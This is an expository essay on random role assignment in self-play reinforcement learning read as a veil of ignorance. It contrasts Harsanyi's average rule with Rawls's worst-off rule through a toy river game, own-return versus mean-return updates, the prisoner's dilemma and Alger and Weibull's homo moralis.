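# Random roles in self-play as a veil of ignorance

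## The veil of ignorance, self-play and random roles

The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment from moral and political philosophy in which people choose the rules of a group without knowing which position in it they will hold. Since nobody can tilt the rules towards their own position, the choice has some claim to be impartial. Role randomization is a machine learning technique in which a program practises a game with copies of itself, and each copy is randomly assigned a position at the start of each round. The program has to learn a way of playing that serves it in any position, much as the people behind the veil need rules they can live with in any position.

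Dividing rent shows how the veil works. Three friends rent a flat with one large bedroom, one ordinary one and one very small one. Suppose they draw lots for the rooms before discussing the rent. Whoever drew the large room will argue for equal shares, and whoever drew the small one will want to divide the rent by floor area. If they instead set a rent for each room before the draw, neither argument favours anyone, because each friend has a one-in-three chance of getting each room. Economists call the time before the draw *ex ante* and the time after it *ex post*. The friends are ignorant of their rooms only ex ante, and the agreement still holds once they know who has which room.

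The friends can still disagree behind the veil. One may want the arrangement with the best average outcome across the three rooms, while another dreads the small room and wants the worst outcome to be as good as possible. The two thinkers most closely associated with the veil disagreed over roughly this question.

### Harsanyi and Rawls

John Harsanyi (1920–2000) was a Hungarian-born economist. Arrow (2001), in *John C. Harsanyi*, recounts how he escaped from a railway station when the Nazis set out to deport his forced-labour unit, fled communist Hungary in 1950, and published two startlingly original papers on welfare, in 1953 and 1955, while living in Australia. He later shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with two other game theorists, John Nash and Reinhard Selten. His device was the impartial observer, a chooser who has, in a phrase from the 1955 paper that the essay *Harsanyi's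 simple “proof” of utilitarianism* reproduces, "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual". The observer imagines taking over that individual's preferences along with the circumstances. If he is also rational in the sense of expected utility theory, which ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of their utilities, then he ranks each social arrangement *x* for *n* people by

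(u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)) / n,

where u₁(x) is the first person's utility under *x*, and so on. That is simply average utility, so Harsanyi had turned a question about fairness into a question about one person's choice under risk and come out a utilitarian. (The economist William Vickrey had sketched the same idea in 1945, almost in passing. Arrow admits that it was easy to overlook.)

The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) taught at Harvard for more than thirty years and first set out his theory systematically in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*. He imagined parties who must agree on principles for the basic institutions of their society. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, race, sex, talents or values, nor even how rich their society is. Rawls argued that they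 would first secure equal basic liberties, then fair equality of opportunity, and would then arrange economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Taken alone, this last concern gives a simple rule that decision theorists call maximin, which is to choose the option whose lowest payoff is highest. In this report, "the worst-off rule" means maximin and "the average rule" means Harsanyi's conclusion. Rawls's full theory also measures people's shares in what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, and puts liberty ahead of wealth.

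The two veils also hide different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes Rawls's veil as thick and Harsanyi's as thin. Harsanyi's observer knows everyone's desires and circumstances, and the only thing he doesn't know is who he is. Rawls objected to giving the chooser so much information, because an unjust society shapes what its members want. If segregation has bred racial prejudice, a chooser who considers all existing desires equally will count the prejudiced ones too.

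It probably matters little that Rawls described an agreement among several parties and Harsanyi a decision by one person. In *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark agree with the philosopher Brian Barry and others that one chooser behind the veil would do as well as many, because Rawls's parties all have the same information and the same objectives. The single learner that commonly fills every position in machine learning is therefore no obstacle to a Rawlsian reading. The thickness of the veil is more of an obstacle, since a program that plays every position thousands of times learns what each is worth.

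### The river game

A small invented game illustrates the disagreement. Two farmers live on the same river. The upstream farmer decides how much water to draw and can *take*, *split* or *share*. The downstream farmer has no move. The numbers are payoffs, which measure how well each farmer does.

| Option | Upstream | Downstream | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 |
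| Split | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Share | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An upstream farmer who cares only about the upstream farm picks take, which gives that farm 10, compared with 9 from split and 5 from share. Split is best under the average rule because, compared with take, it lowers the upstream farmer's payoff by 1 and raises the downstream farmer's by 2, which lifts the average from 5.5 to 6. Share is best under the worst-off rule because its lowest payoff, 5, is higher than the lowest payoff under take or split, even though its total is 10 and split's is 12.

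Each standard selects a different option, so if a trained program ends up playing split, that is evidence about which standard its training has served, at least within this game.

Averaging the payoffs assumes that one unit upstream is worth as much as one unit downstream. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that utilitarianism needs comparisons of gains and losses between people, and economists have argued for decades about whether such comparisons make sense. In the river game they are valid by stipulation, and in a way this is also true in machine learning, because whoever writes the program also sets the payoffs.

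### How a program learns by playing itself

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The agent receives an observation of its situation and chooses an action. Its *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions, usually a neural network whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine how likely each action is. After an action the agent may receive a *reward*, a single number that the designer has defined. An *episode* is one complete run of the game, and the agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards over an episode. In chess, a player might receive no reward until the final move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The river game has one decision and one reward, so reward and return are the same.

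The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected return, meaning the average over all the ways an episode might go. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes this aim as an instance of the maximum expected utility principle. Harsanyi's observer follows the same principle, so the comparison with Harsanyi comes to mind more readily than the one with Rawls.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *self-play* by agents' interactions with copies or past versions of themselves. In the version that matters most for the veil, all the copies are current and share the same weights, so one policy plays every part. A *role* is a position in a game with its own actions, information and payoffs. If the observation includes the role, the policy can play each role differently.

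In *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), one language model plays both sides of a two-player game, and a written instruction at the start tells each copy which player it is. *Vision-Zero* (2025) uses models that process images as well as text, in a game with more players. One player is a spy and the others are civilians. The civilians all get the same image, and the spy gets a different one. Everyone gives clues in turn, followed by a vote on who the spy is.

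Roles like these are rarely equally good to have. The first player to move may have an advantage, and a spy may win more or less often than a civilian however well both play. Both projects deal with this through role-conditioned advantage estimation. The training program keeps a separate estimate of the expected return for each role and judges an action by how far its return exceeds the estimate for that role. This stops the agent from crediting its move for a return that came from having a good role, but it doesn't make the worse roles any better to have. A downstream farmer who gets 3 still has only 3, even though that is a good result for a role that usually gets 1.

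### One training episode

Role randomization adds a lottery to self-play. In the river game, an episode with two copies, A and B, might run like this:

1. The program that runs the game sets up the river with both farms empty.
2. A fair lot places the copies. Half the time A goes upstream and B downstream, and half the time the reverse.
3. Each copy receives its observation, which includes its role.
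4. The upstream copy applies the policy, which yields a probability for each option, perhaps 0.5 for take, 0.3 for split and 0.2 for share. A random draw with these probabilities settles the action. Suppose it comes out as split.
5. The game pays 9 to the upstream copy and 3 to the downstream copy.
6. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights, making split more likely in future if the result was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Both copies run on these weights, so both change.
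7. A new episode begins, with a new lot.

Step 6 leaves open whose result counts: the 9, the 3, or some mixture of the two.

In this procedure, the policy is behind the veil. It has to suit either farm, because the same weights go into the lottery every time. It is a contingency plan of the form "if upstream, do this; if downstream, do that", and it corresponds to the list of rents that the friends drew up before the draw. The copy that acts is not behind the veil, because by step 3 it knows it is upstream, just as the friend in the large bedroom knows which room is whose.

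Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, state the parallel formally. They consider cases where somebody must specify strategies for all the players before knowing the players' roles or starting conditions, such as when writing laws or programming household robots. If every player is equally likely to end up in any given situation, the game of choosing contingency plans in advance is totally symmetric, which means that exchanging the players only exchanges their expected payoffs. They call this the veil of ignorance and refer to both Rawls and Harsanyi. The symmetry is in the choice of plans, so it holds even if the players differ in type and their surroundings are asymmetric.

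This kind of symmetry does not determine which plan to choose. If both copies follow the plan "if upstream, take", each expects 5.5 before the draw (half of 10 plus half of 1). Each expects 6 with "if upstream, split" and 5 with "if upstream, share". All three plans treat the copies equally before the draw, even though "take" leaves the downstream copy with only 1.

### Common payoffs and mixed motives

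Emmons and colleagues study *common-payoff games*, in which all players always receive the same payoff. In one of their examples, two self-driving taxis can serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same group. The taxis have no conflict of interest, but they need to coordinate. If both run the same policy and nothing distinguishes them, the best policy is to toss a fair coin for each taxi, which earns 1.5 on average. If they have distinguishable roles, the plan "first taxi home, second taxi to work" earns the full 2.

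The paper proves that in such games, a shared policy is a Nash equilibrium if no small change made by all the equivalent players together can improve it. This means that no single player could do better by departing from it alone. Gradient methods improve a policy by small steps and search for this sort of local optimum, so the theorem guarantees that at such an optimum, even a much larger departure by one player would bring no gain. The coin toss is such an equilibrium, even though two taxis with an agreed division of labour would earn more.

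But common-payoff games cannot distinguish Harsanyi's average rule from Rawls's worst-off rule. When every player receives the same payoff, the average payoff, the lowest payoff and one's own payoff are equal, so both rules lead to the same choices as self-interest. Zero-sum games such as chess are not much help either. Their payoffs always add up to zero, so the average is zero whatever the players do, and the average rule ranks all outcomes equally.

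The disagreement matters most in *mixed-motive games*, where interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The river game is one even though the two farmers rank the three options in exactly opposite orders, because they share an interest once they might change places. If they swapped farms every season, each would collect 11 over two seasons of take, 12 over two of split and 10 over two of share, so both would prefer split to take. A lottery over roles creates much the same common interest, as long as the farmers choose an option before the draw.

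For a program in training, split gives the highest average reward over the lottery. But the copy that chooses already has the information that it is upstream, and take gives the highest reward in that role. Share is best by neither measure, but it is the only option that leaves everyone with at least 5. Which of the three does training with random roles produce, and why?

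## Drawing the roles and deciding whose payoff drives learning

In the river game, training with the same lottery over roles can produce either take or split, depending on which payoff the learning algorithm attaches to each action. An *own-return update* rewards each copy's actions by that copy's payoff alone, so the policy learns to take. A *mean-return update* rewards every action by the average payoff over all roles, so the policy learns to split. Neither update leads to share.

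### Why the lottery is not enough

The downstream farmer has no move, so a copy's choice affects its own payoff only when it is upstream, where take gives it the highest payoff. A fair lot puts the copy upstream half the time, so it gets this feedback less often, but it still learns to take.

Hiding the role from the copy makes no difference either. Suppose each copy has to choose before it learns which farm it has, and the game ignores the choice of the copy that ends up downstream. If the other copy has chosen split, then take gives an expected payoff of 6.5 (half of 10 plus half of 3), split gives 6 and share gives 4. The half of 3 appears in all three sums because it depends only on the other copy's choice. Before the draw, take and split compare like this:

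| A copy's expected payoff | Other copy chooses take | Other copy chooses split |
|---|---|---|
| It chooses take | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| It chooses split | 5 | 6 |

Take is better than split by 0.5 in both columns. If both copies therefore choose take, they get 5.5 each, but they would get 6 each if both chose split.

A copy that doesn't know its role is as ignorant of its position as a person behind the veil, but that person chooses a rule for everybody, including whoever turns out to live upstream. This is a *binding choice*, meaning that it fixes what the upstream farmer will do, whichever copy that is. Its value is the average payoff of the two farms, so a chooser who cares only about its own expected payoff now prefers split.

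For copies of one program, the choice is binding, because both run on the same weights and any change to those weights changes both copies. The own-return update doesn't account for this. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) prove in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* that the usual update for a shared policy amounts to picking one agent at random and improving its individual reward while the others stay fixed. Sampling more agents makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't change its expected direction.

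They call a resting point of this process a *shared equilibrium*. It is a Nash equilibrium of a higher-level game in which two players each submit a whole policy. Their example is two people who submit chess programs before a coin toss decides who plays white. Each program has to play both colours well, but each person still wants to win. In the river game, the table above shows part of that higher-level game, and "if upstream, take" is its only shared equilibrium.

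Vadori and colleagues also prove that self-play gets arbitrarily close to a shared equilibrium in finitely many steps if every clearly profitable departure from the current policy also raises some fixed measure of skill. In the river game, the upstream payoff is such a measure, so self-play reliably arrives at take.

Players can share weights without sharing interests. *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* (2022) shows this with an extreme case. If each type of agent has its own block of weights inside the shared network, the shared update reduces to independent learning, in which each player improves its own policy for its own benefit. A network that can distinguish upstream from downstream could behave in much the same way.

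### The two updates side by side

Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights after each episode or batch of episodes. Write ∇log π(a | o) for the direction in which to move the weights to make action a more likely after observation o. The algorithm multiplies this direction by a return, so that actions followed by high returns get a larger push. With n copies, where copy i observes oᵢ, takes action aᵢ and earns Rᵢ, the updates are:

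Own return: (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) · Rᵢ

Mean return: Σᵢ ∇log π(aᵢ | oᵢ) · R̄, where R̄ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ)/n

Both formulas contain the factor 1/n, although in the second it is inside R̄. They differ only in that the second replaces Rᵢ with the sum of everyone's returns. Averaged over many episodes, the mean-return formula gives the true slope of the average payoff with respect to the shared weights. The own-return formula omits every term in which one copy's action affects another copy's payoff, and in the river game only those terms protect the downstream farmer.

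The policy in the sample episode plays take with probability 0.5, split with probability 0.3 and share with probability 0.2. The first step of learning makes an action more likely if its payoff is higher than the policy's expected payoff, which is 8.7 if learning uses the upstream payoff and 5.55 if it uses the average payoff.

| Option | Upstream payoff minus 8.7 | Average payoff minus 5.55 |
|---|---|---|
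| Take | +1.3 | −0.05 |
| Split | +0.3 | +0.45 |
| Share | −3.7 | −0.55 |

Under the own-return update, split and take both become more common at first, split only slightly, because split's payoff of 9 is still above the expected 8.7. As take becomes more common, the expected upstream payoff rises above 9, and split then starts to decline too. Under the mean-return update, only split does better than expected.

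Subtracting a baseline does not turn one update into the other. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the own-return update for a single language model that plays both sides of two-player games, weighting each player's turns by that player's own result. It also subtracts a separate baseline for each role, as *Breaking the Impasse* does. Without these baselines, the models stopped reasoning after about 200 training steps and produced empty thinking traces. But a baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. If the upstream baseline is 9, for example, take scores +1, split 0 and share −4, so take still scores highest.

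The SPIRAL games were zero-sum, so the average payoff is always zero and the mean-return update gives every action a weight of zero. Only the own-return update can teach the model anything. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a language model whose single answer contains a strategy for each of two players. If the training program scores that answer once as the first player, for r, and once as the second, for −r, the two updates cancel exactly in every batch. The paper notes that self-play with separate copies avoids this, because the two roles then produce different outputs. Somebody building a chess program therefore has good reason to use own returns, but if they later reuse the same training code for a game like the river game, the trained model will choose take.

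A designer can also combine shared weights with shared rewards, as the early literature often did. *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines reward sharing as all agents receiving the same reward at every moment, and pairs it with one network for all of them. But sharing weights and sharing rewards are separate decisions, and only the decision about rewards determines whose interests the policy serves.

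### A controller that receives a random role's payoff

There is another way to arrive at the mean return, and it is closer to Harsanyi's original picture. Let one controller decide for every role at once. After it has acted, a lot picks one of the n roles and the controller receives that role's payoff. If every role is equally likely, the expected payoff of a plan a is

(1/n) · u₁(a) + (1/n) · u₂(a) + … + (1/n) · uₙ(a),

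which is the average over roles. A controller that picks split receives 9 or 3 with equal probability and so expects 6. It needs no concern for the downstream farmer at all, since it might receive that farmer's payoff and its choice governs both farms.

The controller must act before it learns the result of the lot. If it knew the result first, it would play take when it was getting the upstream payoff and share when it was getting the downstream one. It would then collect 7.5 on average, but the two farms would average only 5.25, less than the 6 they get from an uninformed controller.

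If the program can observe every role's payoff, the lottery adds noise without changing the expected value. An episode of split returns 9 or 3 depending on the role drawn, and an episode of take returns 10 or 1, so their averages are 6 and 5.5. A program that learns only from the drawn payoff would need roughly 470 episodes of each before the gap of 0.5 was twice its standard error. A program that averages both roles' payoffs finds the gap after one episode of each. When the aim is the average rule, drawing a payoff at random seems hard to justify in a simulator whose designer has written down all the payoffs.

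The lottery is more useful when payoffs are hard to observe. If learning how an outcome affected people requires interviewing them, a program could sample one affected person per episode and still get an unbiased estimate of the average payoff. A lottery over positions also gives each copy practice in every role, which matters if the copies have separate weights or memories.

Drawing roles at random can also distinguish identical copies from one another. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a team with an even number n of agents, each choosing 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half of the agents all choose one number and the second half all choose the other, and 0 otherwise. With separate policies, the agents can succeed every time. If they must all use the same policy and have no labels, they can do no better than toss fair coins,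 which succeeds with probability 2/2ⁿ, or one time in 8 for four agents and one time in 512 for ten. Assigning the labels "first half" and "second half" by lot lets the team succeed every time, because one shared policy can then contain an instruction for each label.

A controller that maximizes an average may still treat one of its roles badly. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses a game in which ten roles each name a number from 1 to 100, and a group of roles earns something if exactly four name the same number. One language model advises five of the roles, and its score is their average utility. Its best plan is to have four of them name the same number and the fifth name the next one, where that role can expect almost nothing. If the fifth joined the others, the group would no longer have exactly four members. The model's score also excludes the five roles it does not advise.

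### The prisoner's dilemma

The trouble in the river game can also arise when the roles are equal, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The positions are already interchangeable, so assigning them by lottery changes nothing.

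Let one copy cooperate with probability r and the other with probability q. The first copy's expected payoff is

3rq + 0·r(1 − q) + 5(1 − r)q + 1·(1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + 4q − r − rq.

An own-return update holds fixed the other copy's probability of cooperating, q, and differentiates a copy's expected payoff with respect to its own probability of cooperating, r. The slope is −(1 + q), which is negative for every q, so every update makes cooperation less likely. Both copies end up defecting and get 1 each.

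If both copies share a policy, r = q. The expected payoff becomes 1 + 3q − q², and its slope is 3 − 2q, which lies between 1 and 3. Every mean-return update therefore makes cooperation more likely, and both copies end up with a payoff of 3. The two slopes differ by 4 − q, which is the effect of one copy's cooperation on the other's payoff.

When both copies cooperate with probability q = 0.5, each expects 2.25. By the own-return calculation, which holds the other copy at 0.5, a copy would gain 0.15 by lowering its probability to 0.4. But both copies receive the new weights, so both cooperate with probability 0.4 and each expects 2.04.

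The choice between take and split before the draw has the same structure, because its payoffs of 6.5, 6, 5.5 and 5 have the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0. Random roles turned a game in which only one farmer could act into a dilemma in which both farmers face the same choice, but they couldn't solve that dilemma.

Experimental results mostly match the arithmetic. *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests a grid version in which two agents can each head for a nearby goal in the middle or a farther one on their own side. Agents that learned from their own rewards both went for the middle and collided, and each had an expected reward of about 0.5. Two other methods learned to cooperate after the experimenters tuned the rewards by hand to favour the average return. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) explains why. When two teammates fully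 share their rewards, the only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma changes from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. With the payoffs used here, a player who shares rewards equally gets 3 from mutual cooperation, 2.5 if exactly one player defects and 1 from mutual defection, so cooperating is better whatever the other does, even for two learners with nothing else in common.

Language models start out more inclined to cooperate because of their earlier training. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning weakens this inclination in social dilemmas and produces opportunistic agents that can exploit even advanced models. It tests a remedy that keeps the learners separate but makes each one take into account how the others learn.

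Repeated play can allow some cooperation even when agents learn from their own payoffs, because defecting today may provoke defection tomorrow. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) put 900 agents on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with the same four neighbours at every step. All the agents used one network, but each earned its own payoff and could see what its neighbours had done in the previous round. Cooperation survived when the agents rarely acted at random and collapsed as they did so more often, especially when defection was very tempting. Splitting the population into ten groups, each with its own network, made the collapse less severe. Weng and Lee conclude that incentives alone can't explain the collapse and attribute much of it to the single shared network. Their agents learned the values of actions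 rather than following the policy gradients above, so the slopes don't carry over directly. Still, the experiment suggests that sharing weights does not in itself produce cooperation.

Training on collective rewards doesn't guarantee cooperation in other games. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a language model trained towards a collective objective and then tested on a public goods game, in which each player decides how much of an endowment to put in a common pot. Contributions averaged 81% of the endowment at training step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and recovered to only 50–53% near the end, at steps 186 to 200. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout. In their reasoning, the agents came to mention the safety of the guaranteed payoff almost every time, while openly self-interested language did not increase, so the fall may have had more to do with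 caution than greed. The mean-return derivation guarantees a direction of improvement in the game that supplies the returns, but the public goods game was used only for testing.

### When the best shared policy is also an equilibrium

Training a shared policy on mean returns improves the policy as a whole, but a single copy might still do better by deviating from it. Emmons and colleagues prove that a locally optimal shared policy is a Nash equilibrium if all players receive a common payoff. Without common payoffs, this can fail. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best shared policy is to always cooperate, but one copy that switches to defecting gets 5 instead of 3, so the policy is not an equilibrium when each copy receives its own payoff. If every copy instead receives the average of the two payoffs, the theorem applies, and a lone defector gets 2.5 instead of 3.

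The restriction matters because the proof relies on the switcher's gain being everybody's gain. Suppose a single player could raise the common payoff by switching to some action, and let all the equivalent players move a tiny probability ε towards it. The chance that exactly one of them switches is roughly proportional to ε, while the chance that two or more switch is roughly proportional to ε², which is far smaller. The benefit of single switches therefore outweighs any harm from simultaneous ones, so this small shared change improves the policy, which means the policy wasn't locally optimal. The argument fails in the prisoner's dilemma because the defector gains 2 while the other player loses 3.

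The veil of ignorance makes the choice of plans symmetric, which extends the theorem to many games that look asymmetric, but it doesn't create the common payoff. In their worked example of the veil, Emmons and colleagues stipulate the common payoff by having two robots care about the sum of their utilities. The robots reach a resource that only one can use. Each privately knows whether its need is high or low, which are equally likely, and the resource is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need. If both are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that one gets it. If both are aggressive, they destroy it. The best shared plan is to be cautious when need is low and aggressive with probability 1/6 when it is high. By the stated payoffs, this gives the pair 5.04 on average. The paper prints 4.28, which appears to be a slip in the final sum. Letting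 only the first robot be aggressive, and only when its need is high, would give 5.25, but this requires different plans for the two robots.

If each robot instead learns from its own payoff, with the veil and the random needs unchanged, learning pushes both robots towards constant aggression. Whatever a robot's need, being aggressive doubles its expected payoff unless the other robot is certain to be aggressive, because against a cautious robot aggression always wins the resource, while caution wins it only half the time. When both robots are always aggressive, they always destroy the resource and get nothing. The entire difference between 5.04 and 0 comes from assuming that the robots care about the sum of their payoffs.

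Even with a common payoff, an equilibrium only rules out a gain from one player changing strategy alone. In the taxi game, if one taxi stops tossing a fair coin and favours the passengers going home, the other does better by favouring those going to work. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside some degenerate cases, a shared optimum remains stable under small joint changes of this kind if and only if it involves no randomizing.

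To see how often the best shared policy is unstable under joint departures, they generated 100 common-payoff games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. For every game, they kept the best shared policy from 20 optimization attempts. When they drew the payoffs completely at random, this policy was unstable in 36% to 60% of the games, depending on size. It was unstable in none of the coordination games, where the best outcomes always have everyone doing the same thing. If players in the unstable random games all adjust at once to the worst possible tiny differences in their payoffs, the average loss is between 56% and 90%.

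These percentages describe teams that fail to coordinate. Emmons and colleagues left out the prisoner's dilemma because, they argue, it can't become a symmetric common-payoff game without losing its essential structure. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains the coordination problem in terms of reinforcement learning. A central planner can treat a common-payoff game as a single decision problem, but independent learners can't, because even if they know the best achievable value, they don't know which of several equally good joint plans the others will follow.

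These difficulties don't arise for "split" in the river game under a mean-return update, because only one copy acts in each episode, the best plan is deterministic, and a copy that switches to "take" lowers the average return.

### Harsanyi's two lotteries

Harsanyi used a lottery over persons in two quite different theories, and role randomization resembles both. His impartial observer, described earlier, belongs to welfare economics, and the article *Harsanyi, John Charles* traces it to his first publication, in 1953.

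The other lottery comes from game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considers players who don't know each other's payoffs, resources or information. Two firms competing on price, for example, may not know each other's costs. Each firm's best price depends on what it believes about the other's costs, what it believes the other believes about its own, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this infinite regress by supposing that chance draws a *type* for each player at the start, from a probability distribution that all the players know. A player's type covers everything private about it. Each player then learns its own type and maximizes its own expected payoff. Harsanyi's Nobel lecture, *Games with Incomplete Information* (1994), was about this work.

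In a game with random types, a strategy is a function from types to actions, so it has the same form as a policy that observes its role. The training that Vadori and colleagues study also draws each agent's type at the start of an episode. Randomizing roles while each agent learns from its own return is, in effect, playing such a game, and it does not make the policy impartial. A firm that draws low costs will use them to undercut its rival, just as a copy that draws the upstream farm will take the water.

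The probabilities also mean different things. In a game with random types, they represent what the players know about the world, so if nine firms in ten have high costs, the probability of a high-cost type is 0.9. The moral observer's probabilities are equal because everyone's interests are to count equally, and they stay equal whatever the facts about the population.

Harsanyi was a little uncomfortable with the moment before the draw in his theory of games, calling it an "unrealistic assumption" that a player should exist for a time without knowing its own type. Selten had suggested a version to him in which every possible type is a separate player with its own strategy, and a lottery selects those who play. In the river game, this would give an upstream player and a downstream player who never change places, and the upstream player would choose take. That version doesn't work for the moral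 observer, who must judge before becoming anyone in particular. A neural network does have a moment before the draw, because its weights exist before the program assigns the farms.

### Role weights

Nothing forces a builder to give every role the same chance. Return to the controller that receives one role's payoff, and let p be the probability that it receives the upstream one. The three options are then worth:

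Take: 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p

Split: 9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p

Share: 5

Take is better than split when 1 + 9p > 3 + 6p, or p > 2/3. Split is better than share when 3 + 6p > 5, or p > 1/3. So take is best when p is above 2/3, split when p is between 1/3 and 2/3, and share when p is below 1/3.

| Probability of the upstream payoff | Take | Split | Share | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3.25 | 4.5 | 5 | Share |
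| 1/2 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 | Split |
| 3/4 | 7.75 | 7.5 | 5 | Take |

The probabilities act as *role weights*, which set how much the learner counts each role's interests. Harsanyi's equal chances fall in the middle of the range that leads to split, so small errors in the weights wouldn't change the result here. The builder has to specify that the two farmers count equally, because training can't discover it. Some builders let an adversary adjust the weights, shifting them towards whichever role is doing worst.

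A biased lot doesn't always bias the role weights. Suppose the program puts copy A upstream in nine episodes out of ten, but both copies share their parameters and the update averages both payoffs. Every episode still contributes one upstream and one downstream payoff, so the role weights remain one half each. The bias matters only if the lot also decides whose payoff counts, as when the program learns from copy A's payoff alone while the choice binds both copies. The own-return update leads to "take" whichever copy is upstream, as a weight of 1 on the upstream farm would in this game.

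The number of positions can also change the weights. If the river had three downstream farms, each receiving the downstream payoff, an equal chance of being any of the four farmers would put the upstream weight at 1/4. Share would then have the best average. The worst-off rule also chooses share, but it does so by giving priority to the lowest payoff, whereas here share wins because more people live downstream.

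A builder can add practice in one role without giving that role more moral weight. Suppose the controller should see the upstream payoff in 80% of episodes, perhaps because that payoff is easier to measure, but the two farmers should count equally. The program can multiply each upstream payoff by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each downstream payoff by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The expected value of take is then 0.8 × 6.25 plus 0.2 × 2.5, or 5.5 as before, and the same correction gives 6 for split and 5 for share.

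## When copies of an agent learn to choose for each other

The mean-return update leads to split because the designer included the downstream farmer's payoff in the reward. Copies that learn only from their own payoffs can also learn to split if their choices are correlated or if each can punish the other for taking.

### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe a player who is partly selfish and partly concerned to do whatever would be best if everyone did it. Let π(x, y) be the payoff from playing x against somebody who plays y. Homo moralis maximizes

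(1 − k) · π(x, y) + k · π(x, x),

where k, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. One can read k as the probability that the other player does the same thing. At k = 0 this is ordinary self-interest. At k = 1 it is the player whom Alger and Weibull call homo kantiensis, after Immanuel Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everybody to follow.

In the river game with random roles, a copy that chooses x gets the upstream payoff of x half the time. The other half of the time it is downstream and gets whatever the other copy's choice leaves it, and with probability k that choice is x as well. After dropping the common factor of one half and the part that doesn't depend on x, the options are worth:

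Take: 10 + k

Split: 9 + 3k

Share: 5 + 5k

Split is better than take when k exceeds 1/2. Share would beat split only if k were above 2, so it never wins. A high degree of morality therefore leads to the average rule in this game, but even the highest degree does not lead to the worst-off rule.

Each of these sums is the upstream payoff plus k times the downstream payoff, which looks like altruism. Laslier (2021), in *Universalization and altruism*, proves a general version of this resemblance. If homo moralis players choose a plan for both roles before a fair draw, any plan that is stable among them is also stable among altruists who know their roles and add k times the other player's payoff to their own. (A later version of the paper limits this result to plans without randomizing.) The copy counts the downstream payoff because it might be downstream itself, facing somebody who chooses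 as it does, so it needs no sympathy for the downstream farmer.

The converse fails in a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 2.5 and the other player gets 0. Altruists can sustain cooperation if they give the other's payoff a weight of at least 1/4, but homo moralis needs a k of at least 1/3. This is because an altruist who knows the role considers changing only that role's action, while homo moralis also considers a plan that defects in both roles. Considering both roles together can also help cooperation, since altruists can keep defecting on each other at weights up to 2/3, but homo moralis only at a k up to 1/2.

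In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, homo moralis comes between the two updates. If both copies cooperate with probability q, the own-return slope is −(1 + q), and one copy's cooperation changes the other's payoff by 4 − q. Homo moralis counts a fraction k of that effect, so its slope is

−(1 + q) + k(4 − q).

At k = 0 this is the own-return slope, and at k = 1 it is the mean-return slope. Both copies always defect if k is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if k is 2/3 or more. Between those values, they settle at q = (4k − 1)/(1 + k), so at k = 1/2 they cooperate two-thirds of the time.

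Alger and Weibull also explain where k might come from. In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs, cannot see each other's preferences, and reproduce according to their payoffs. Suppose a few newcomers with different preferences appear, and each meets another newcomer with probability s. If the residents play x and the newcomers play y, a newcomer earns (1 − s) · π(y, x) + s · π(y, y) on average, which is the homo moralis formula with k = s. If the residents already maximize that formula, newcomers cannot earn more by playing differently, so evolution favours a degree of morality equal to s. Where the roles are unequal but equally likely, Alger and Weibull say that evolution selects preferences behind a veil of ignorance.

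For strangers who meet at random, s is 0 and selfishness is stable. For siblings who each inherit one parent's preferences at random, s is 1/2, so siblings on the river would be indifferent between take and split. A training program also fixes something like s. This value is 1 if the program tests each new version of a policy against itself, and 0 if it tests the new version against the old one. The own-return update holds the other copy fixed, so its value is 0.

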